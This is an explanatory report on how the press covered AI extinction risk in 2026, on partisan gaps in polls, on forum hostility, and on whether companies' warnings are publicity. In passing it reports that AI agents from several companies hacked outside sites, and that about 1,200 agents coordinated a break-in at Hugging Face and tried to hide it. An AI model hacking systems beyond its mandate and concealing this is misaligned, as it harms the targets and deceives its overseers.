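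By November, the press was covering the threat to humanity partly as an angle on a business story, Anthropic's stock market flotation. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, wrote for Channel 4 News on 20 November that investors would have only themselves to blame if things went wrong, because "Doomer Dario" had warned them. Kennedy also interviewed Hinton, who was pleased that Anthropic spoke openly about the dangers of its own technology. Hinton's repeated appearances show how much of the coverage still depended on one famous, willing source.

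TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* describes a run of alarms about encryption that followed in late November and early December. The Guardian reported that AI companies were holding back a discovery that could disrupt the security of banks and governments within months, and the US National Security Agency spoke of "a significant threat" to information security. Technology companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare then signed an open letter urging organisations to adopt new kinds of encryption.

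By December, some columnists had tired of the warnings. In *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, published in The Irish Times on 6 December, Jennifer O'Connell (2026) wrote that the people giving them never seemed able to name a project or company that someone could shut down. Forlini had made nearly the same complaint about Coxon three months earlier. The complaint fits the encryption letter much less well, because that letter named the danger and told organisations what to do about it. Coming after months of warnings about the end of the world, the letter could evidently still be taken for another of them.

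These individual articles can't show whether total coverage rose or fell after September, but they do show that editors were still commissioning stories about extinction in late November. The two questions that interviewers had struggled with in the first week, how extinction would happen and where the numbers came from, had received little further attention.

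## Is the public split along party lines?

Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Since 2023, though, Democrats and liberals have become more worried about AI, while worry among Republicans and conservatives has stayed the same or fallen. In polls from 2026, the gap between the two sides ranges from zero to 24 percentage points, depending on the question.

### How wide is the gap?

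Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The conservative outlet The Blaze stressed how closely left and right agreed in *Poll* (2026). The liberal site Talking Points Memo also saw little difference between the parties in *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*

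Both outlets are right about the most extreme answer, since 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But another 26% of the left and 17% of the right saw a significant risk, and 29% and 27% saw a moderate one. In total, 72% of the left and 61% of the right saw at least a moderate risk. If each group had about 700 people, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 5 points, so the 11-point difference is probably real.

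Other pollsters found wider gaps. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in 2026 about AI causing the end of humanity. In a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC from 24 to 28 September, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

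| Opinion | When | Democrats, liberals or left | Republicans, conservatives or right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | September 2026 | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | September 2026 | 72% | 61% | 11 |
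| Companies should pause development | September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2026 | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Part of the variation comes from which groups the polls compare. Public First sorted people by their 2024 vote, while YouGov's 17-point gap is between liberals and conservatives, which leaves out moderates. As an invented example, suppose that 52% of moderates are concerned, that Democratic voters are 60% liberal and 40% moderate, and that Republican voters are 70% conservative and 30% moderate. With YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives, 57% of Democratic voters and 46% of Republican voters would then be concerned. The gap would be 11 points between voters instead of 17 between ideologies, even though nobody's opinion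 had changed.

The two pollsters also asked different questions. Public First asked people to estimate the risk, while YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults that April how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Someone can see a moderate risk and feel little concern, perhaps because they trust the people in charge to deal with it. The same year, YouGov found that Americans ranked threats to humanity in a different order when asked about likelihood than when asked about concern. If Republicans trust the current government more than Democrats do, they could agree with Democrats about the risk and still worry less.

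The size of the gap also depends on the answer options. Public First offered several grades of risk, and the gap between left and right was 11 points for at least a moderate risk, 9 points for a significant risk or worse (43% on the left and 34% on the right), and zero for a near-certain risk. The Economist poll's gap is in the share of each party that chose the strongest word available, "very", so a party difference in intensity shows up there even if many Republicans consider the risks fairly serious.

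The lack of a "not sure" option in the AP-NORC poll probably had little effect on the share who said AI was advancing too quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) offered that option to 5,119 adults in February, and 16% chose it, but 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll. Most of those who chose "not sure" seem to be people who would otherwise have said the pace was about right or too slow.

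### Which side moved?

There was no party gap in July 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach. The level of agreement means little because "could eventually" is easy to agree with, but it was equally easy for both parties.

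YouGov's later figures show that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026 the liberal share had risen by 19 points and the conservative share had fallen by one. This is partisan sorting, because ideology now helps to predict an opinion that it hardly predicted before, but nearly all the change was among liberals.

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked a milder question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the Democratic share answering "more concerned" rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The Republican share fell from 59% to 50% between 2023 and 2025. The national figure barely changed over that period because the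 rise among Democrats offset the fall among Republicans.

The parties became less divided on this question in Pew's polling, as a 13-point gap closed. But their relative positions shifted in the same direction as in YouGov's polling, and if that shift continued after June 2025, Democrats would now be the more worried party on Pew's measure too. Pew's question also covers every reason to dislike AI, from lost privacy to lost jobs, so answers to it may not track fear of extinction.

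Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government can regulate AI effectively, a reversal since 2024. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to do so in 2024. In February 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%. Much of this swing may have little to do with AI, because people tend to trust a government run by their own party, and the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the surveys. The figures for companies are harder to explain that way, since the companies did not change hands. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, widening the gap between the parties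 from one point to twelve.

The newest partisan split may be over how fast AI is advancing. In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on nearly the same question, and most of the difference between the two polls was among Republicans. Between the polls, President Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "hoax". The timing is suggestive, but the pollsters used different samples and slightly different wording. A single pollster asking twice would provide much better evidence.

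None of this is issue polarisation, in which opinions move towards opposite ends. Pew's trend is the best test because the question's wording stayed the same. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. The share more excited than concerned halved, from 18% to 9%, when it should have grown if opinion were splitting. Those who felt both equally fell from 45% to 37%. The public has moved towards concern, and most of the shift happened by 2023.

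The age gap in concern about AI has nearly disappeared. In 2024, 39% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59% of those aged 65 and over. By 2026, the figure for the younger group had risen to 55%, while the figure for the older group was still 59%. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, which reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, shows a similar pattern. The share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 7 points in two years, but by 13 points among both liberals and voters under 30.

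Party is still a poor predictor of what any one person thinks. In an American study from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that all the characteristics it examined together explained only 8% of the variation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll in mid-September, likewise reported that opinions did not closely follow age or party. These findings are compatible with YouGov's 17-point gap. If liberals and conservatives were equally numerous, guessing that every liberal was concerned and every conservative was not would be right about 58% of the time, compared with about 52% for guessing that everybody was concerned.

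### Where the politicians stand

Trump has refused to slow AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. On 19 September he announced plans for an "AI Force". The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, and wanted development slowed until they were in place.

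The parties look less divided over AI than over climate change, because some prominent figures on the right are also alarmed. On 15 September Sanders appeared at a Washington forum called the Pro-Human Assembly with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser and a well-known figure on the populist right. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Sanders as saying that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and that a handful of the richest people in the world were making nearly all the decisions. Senator Ted Cruz, also on the right, had voiced alarm too. The dispute on the right is partly between people who fear losing to China and people who distrust large technology companies.

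Trump's voters are divided over whether to pause AI development. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Politico poll, shows that when given two statements to choose from, 44% of them chose the one saying that AI is already advanced enough and further development should pause, and 40% chose the one saying that work on more powerful models should continue because of the benefits. Yet nearly half of Trump's voters also thought the US should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Some probably hold both opinions, perhaps without noticing that they conflict.

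Support for restraint looks much broader when people can choose something milder than a pause. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave respondents four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these delayed development. These majorities are too large to come from one party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, before the extinction warnings, and found that even among Republicans, 53% said the government had done too little.

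The parties' supporters differ more in their reasons. In the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties considered it highly important to protect workers and keep AI under human control. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats put more on the environment. In an earlier AP poll, about two-thirds of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects. The Democratic share had risen from half in 2025. But roughly 60% of people in each party wanted limits on new data centres. A Republican might oppose a data centre because of the electricity bill, while a Democrat might oppose the same one because of its emissions.

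Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In April 2026, voters were almost evenly split over which would handle it better, with 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans (Fox News, 2026). When AP-NORC let people choose neither party in September, about 40% did. Only about half of those who identify with a party thought their own was better equipped to deal with AI. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. Many voters who follow their party on taxes or immigration have no settled party position to follow on AI.

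### How deep is the concern?

Polls that ask only about AI can't show whether people think about it at other times. The Argument, an American magazine, tested this with a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues.

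So only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue. That is around 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes the 7% and 5% figures rough, but thinking that AI will probably kill everyone apparently does very little to make someone vote on it.

The headline's "don't care" goes too far, because a voter struggling with rent and medical bills already has two issues to name ahead of AI. Similarly, far more AI researchers gave extinction a meaningful probability than named it as their greatest worry. Still, people who really expected AI to kill them would surely name it too, so many probably mean something weaker by "likely". In YouGov's 2023 survey, 44% of Americans considered AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. A good part of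 any such figure must come from people who only mean that they can't rule it out.

Americans also worry more about ordinary dangers than about rogue AI. Quinnipiac found that 38% were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. But when the same people had to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, but said he didn't know where things would end up and couldn't control it anyway.

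Shallow opinions can change quickly. Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls had long shown that voters opposed overturning Roe v. Wade but gave little indication of how badly overturning it would hurt Republicans. The Argument's poll also came three months before the September warnings. By the end of September, 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter rules for AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Respondents could state that preference without giving up any other issue, so the result doesn't show that AI had become a priority.

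### Is the gap American?

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Canada, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. Across these five countries and the United States, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 45% and 51% wanted a pause. The American figure for the first question, 63%, was near the top of the range but not unusual. Wariness of rapid development was common among supporters of different parties in all six countries, especially in Europe and Canada, but party differences were more noticeable in the United States.

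This is fairly good evidence that fear of AI isn't inherently left-wing. It also fits with how few European leaders have campaigned against caution as Trump has. Ursula von der Leyen, a conservative, supported a more careful approach to the most powerful models that month. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* drew on a survey in nine countries. It found that men were more positive about AI than women in every country, and that people generally wanted rules rather than bans. It assumed that Europe did not yet have a culture war over AI, and warned European progressives against importing one in which the left "owns the fear and the right owns the future".

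Canadian opinion also shows that a sense of danger has little to do with support for a remedy. Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025) reports that half of Canadians considered AI a threat to humanity in September 2025, up four points from 2023, but the share who wanted to slow its development had fallen six points, to 49%.

Concern outside the US also looks shallower when people weigh AI against other dangers. In the Western countries covered by YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, only 9% to 16% of people put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. Public First asked a broader question of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five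 years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). But they could have been thinking about their jobs as easily as their survival.

### Do the two sides dislike each other?

None of these polls asked people how they feel about those who disagree with them on AI, so they don't measure affective polarisation. The closest evidence comes from Reddit, a website divided into user-run discussion forums. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and mid-June 2026. They compared 21 forums devoted to attacking, defending or arguing about AI with four large forums for general discussion of it.

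A language model labelled each post as toxic or not, using a standard definition of a toxic post as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make you leave a discussion. After the team removed deleted and very short posts, the model labelled 30.0% of posts in the forums devoted to the conflict as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. In a sample that people also labelled, about a quarter of the posts the model called toxic were not, and it missed about a fifth of the toxic posts. These errors partly offset each other, and neither is nearly large enough to explain a sevenfold difference.

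In the general forums, two-thirds of toxic posts attacked AI systems or the companies that make them. In the pro-AI forums, 67% attacked people who oppose AI, and in the anti-AI forums, 47% attacked people who support it. The pro-AI forums had the higher overall rate of toxicity (36% against 29%), but individual forums varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The attacks on people that Zhang and colleagues found are a real case of affective polarisation, but a narrow one. They chose these forums because the forums exist for the quarrel, so we should expect more insults there than elsewhere. Much of the quarrel is over AI-generated art. One forum for defending AI art and one for opposing AI supplied more than half of the posts, while the forum called AIDangers supplied about 2%. Artists and AI enthusiasts can despise each other without disagreeing about the risk of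 extinction.

The toxic share of posts rose from 24% in 2023 to 30% in 2024 and has been roughly level since. The number of posts grew much faster, from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. At those rates, the forums went from about 30 toxic posts a month to about 1,400, so a reader could reasonably feel that hostility had surged, although the average post was only slightly more likely to be toxic. When OpenAI's new image generator set off a row in March 2025 over pictures imitating the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, the number of posts more than doubled but the toxic share hardly changed.

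The two sides have also come to use the same tactics. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI forum said they were banning AI supporters by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. Three years later, a member of a pro-AI forum asked why the forum didn't have a bot to ban opponents of AI.

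## Does coverage of extinction risk change what people think?

Reading headlines about extinction makes people slightly more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't seem to make them care less about the harm AI already does. It is still unclear whether such coverage also makes AI a partisan issue, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this.

Each of these effects needs its own evidence. To show that coverage makes people more afraid, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to read it and find more fear among them than among the rest, preferably weeks later. To show that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, they would have to find that it made readers less concerned about those harms or led to fewer hearings, grants or articles about them. To show that coverage makes AI partisan, they would have to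 find that it pushes Democrats and Republicans apart, since frightening both parties equally would leave AI no more partisan than before.

### The distraction argument

When the first extinction warnings appeared in 2023, critics were already complaining that they distracted from AI's present harms. That year Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that the real threats from AI were wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. A *Nature* editorial made a similar argument. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public assesses risk, quotes the editorial's advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

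Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, revived the argument in The Intercept on 14 September, days after several AI executives had called for a slowdown. She thought it was a waste of time to guess whether they meant it, and wrote that either way, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

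The timing has other explanations. Jacob Coxon, who set off the September debate, was not an executive, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's website that summer. Opposition to data centres also grew during three years of extinction warnings, so the warnings can't have stopped it, although it might have grown faster without them.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of extinction talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer. He believes every warning advertises how powerful the technology is, which leads investors to put in billions more, and that the resulting concentration of power is itself dangerous. He also thinks safety advocates have raised perhaps a billion dollars without producing a working solution to the problem they describe. Marcus offers no evidence that the warnings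 caused the investment. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the September alarm, which counts slightly against Marcus's argument, though a few days of share prices are weak evidence about ten years of venture capital.

Zuckerman reports that in October Marcus suggested people think less about p(doom) and more about "P(dystopia)", the chance that governments use AI surveillance to keep themselves in power. Zuckerman adds that such a government might last for generations. Many safety advocates would also count a government that could never be removed as an existential catastrophe, so the dispute is partly about which catastrophe to worry about.

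Officials have adopted the word "distraction" for different purposes. The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract British policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful". Lennard wants governments to confront AI companies, while Krishnan belongs to an administration that wants to remove obstacles for them.

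All versions of the argument depend on attention being scarce. Space on a front page and time on a committee's timetable are plainly limited, but it is less obvious that worry is, since a parent who starts to fear traffic doesn't stop fearing illness.

### Testing the argument on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether worry about extinction displaces other worries. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The February study had 3,000 American participants, the May study had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June study had 4,800 Americans. The researchers balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

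The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ between the sets.

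In the first study, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes, a measure the researchers call capability. They later realised that this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how much it would matter. In the second study, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

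| Effect of the extinction headlines on | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
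| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by luck if the headlines did nothing. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would fall below 0.05 by luck alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

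The extinction headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was small. Ratings rose by 0.28 points, or 7% of the scale's range, and on a separate ten-point scale the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Ratings of immediate harms mostly rose as well. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

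In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. Distraction would produce a fall like this, and the result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study found a slight rise instead. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is consistent with a real fall of up to about 0.2 points but not with one of 0.42. If extinction headlines do distract readers in this way, the effect is very small.

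The evidence that coverage of extinction risk frightens readers is weaker than it first appears. It comes from a question about whether AI is capable of causing a disaster, and someone can believe that it is without worrying about it.

### Lawmakers, funders and editors

Some safety advocates think the experiments settled the matter. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

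The experiment showed some people extra headlines without removing any others. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest, and readers who never hear of the arrest can't worry about it. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, whereas the critics object to years of coverage.

A survey of the public can't show what happens inside institutions either. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If extinction warnings lead it to replace four of them with hearings on superintelligence, the critics are right, even if every member still cares about bias as much as before. They are wrong if the committee keeps all ten and adds four on superintelligence. Researchers could count grants, bills and news stories in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026),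 a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against distraction in individuals but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulators still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave well-documented harms in a "visibility gap".

Travis M.'s *Study Report* on Clearer Thinking's survey of 403 Americans gives some further evidence that worries about AI go together. People who were more concerned about any one of 16 issues tended to be more concerned about every other. The average correlation was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means that two concerns rise and fall together perfectly. Some of this probably reflects people who choose high numbers whatever the question. But the results still count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, because those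 more concerned about superintelligence also tended to be more concerned about jobs and deepfakes.

### Why the September polls can't isolate coverage

Longer exposure to the argument may have a larger effect than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk and discussion about extinction risk. The median estimate of the risk, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the views of people who knew least about the subject changed most. The audience was not typical, since its starting estimate was ten times the median among AI researchers. The survey also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so some people may have raised their estimates simply because the speaker expected them to.

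The effect of real coverage on ordinary people is hard to measure by comparing polls from before and after Coxon's resignation on 8 September, because so much else happened around that time. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* lists the incidents that companies disclosed that summer. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in in late July, and in late August a longer investigation revealed that about 1,200 agents had coordinated it and tried to hide it. Anthropic and Meta admitted that their agents had also hacked other companies. In September, OpenAI acknowledged attacks on a German wiki and on RubyGems, a library of code that many programmers rely on.

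If a poll in late September found more fear than one in June, the cause could be the extinction warnings, the break-ins, the row over data centres or a rise in worry that was already under way. Most people also learned of the break-ins from the news, so even perfect data on who followed the news would not separate the effect of alarming coverage from the effect of the events themselves.

Opposite effects could also cancel out. A poll in late September found that about as many Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly as a different pollster had found in February. The coverage may have had no effect, or it may have alarmed some people while President Trump's talk of a "hoax" reassured others. The pollsters' different methods may also have hidden a change.

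A survey already under way on 8 September would be more informative. Researchers could compare people who answered on the 6th or 7th with those who answered on the 10th or 11th, leaving less time for anything else to change people's minds. They would still have to check that the same kinds of people answered before and after, and they would learn only about the first few days.

### Is coverage making AI partisan?

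In communication research, an issue becomes politicised when people take opposed positions on it, the media cover it intensely and the public considers it relevant. Allaham and colleagues take these conditions from the political scientists Pieter De Wilde and E. E. Schattschneider. An issue can meet all three conditions without becoming partisan, because the opposing sides need not be political parties.

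AI only partly meets the condition of opposed positions. Party leaders disagree about a slowdown, but some prominent Republicans are alarmed, and the left is also divided. The Intercept called the warnings a distraction in the same month that The Nation told its readers to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the parties' opinions of AI companies have also diverged.

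There is more agreement about regulation. University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from the summer when the White House came out against regulating AI. People in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities of both favoured all five regulations they considered. The White House also wanted to stop states from passing their own AI laws, and the Institute for Family Studies (2026), an advocacy group, found strong opposition to this in both parties. On these questions at least, many Republicans did not follow the president's position.

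Coverage of AI in general is intense, but coverage of extinction risk comes in bursts. As recently as March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy observed in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that everyone had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

Public relevance is the weakest of the three for extinction, because few voters rank AI among their top issues. Jobs, data centres and schools affect more people's lives, and AI seems more likely to become a political issue through them.

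Even where the parties have moved apart, the press may not be responsible. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 American state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed laws on AI. Legislators from both parties could cooperate at first because AI wasn't yet associated with either party. Cooperation became harder as AI became linked to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions, as lobbyists organised, and as debate moved from vague principles to firm rules. Fewer than 2% of the legislators invited took part, so the case studies are stronger evidence than the survey. This account explains the split without news coverage, though reporters could speed it up by presenting AI as part of an existing dispute between the parties.

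Researchers could test whether a messenger's party affects how people respond to an extinction warning by showing them the same warning, attributed at random to a Democratic senator, a Republican senator or nobody. No published experiment seems to have done this. The nearest may be *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment that ran from 21 August to 1 November 2026. In one condition, participants think about their economic identity before they divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The experiment varies how people see themselves rather than who is warning them, and it has no results yet.

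The only evidence on messengers comes from Engagious, a messaging consultancy. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, the consultants replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Both groups then began to find catastrophe plausible.

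Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules, and it gives no sample sizes. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so something other than the executives may have put conservatives off. But the result fits Jacobson and colleagues' argument that advocates people associate with one party, including technology executives, can provoke opposition from the other.

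The consultants now recommend starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children before moving on to catastrophe. Advocates who followed that advice would publicise the same harms that Lennard says extinction talk hides. They might not need to mention extinction at all, because participants in the first round supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they were worried about a catastrophe.

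## Are warnings from AI companies evidence or publicity?

A warning from an AI company can be both sincere and good for business. The benefit to the company doesn't show that the warning is false, but it does make the company's word weak evidence on its own. Specific tests and accidents give reporters stronger evidence, provided somebody outside the company can check them.

### Why people suspect publicity

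In the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Garance Burke looked at what the two companies stood to gain as they called for a slowdown in September 2026. Both planned to sell shares to the public and wanted a say in how governments would control their technology. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought they were presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and so building a "moat" against smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the industry was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, data centres or AI in warfare.

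Gary Marcus shares an older suspicion that warnings about AI's power work as advertisements for it. Critics call this "criti-hype". In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw credits the word to Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, and illustrates it with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray". Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds is repeating the company's sales pitch, if disapprovingly.

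In that example, the critics spread the hype. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applies the word to the companies themselves, which he says criticise their own products to make them look powerful. He thinks journalists gave the industry publicity worth a fortune that September by repeating its round numbers. He does consider AI-designed bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure serious risks, but complains that constant exaggeration makes people less likely to believe in them.

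In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that executives' alarm makes their products seem powerful and therefore valuable, and that protesters who treat "AI" as a single creature with a will of its own unintentionally support the same story. They call this an inverted moral panic because the manufacturers stir up fear of their own products, whereas in a classic moral panic politicians and newspapers stir up fear of outsiders. But a moral panic is by definition out of proportion to the harm, so calling the extinction warnings a moral panic assumes that the danger is small, which is disputed.

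Bode argues that, besides distracting the public, doomsday rhetoric serves to overstate what software can do, prepare the way for laws that protect established companies, and put some distance between executives and their bad choices. That last use matters a lot in accident reporting, because a story about an escaped machine has less room for the people who were supposed to contain it. Bode also wrote that nobody was really slowing down, but within days OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

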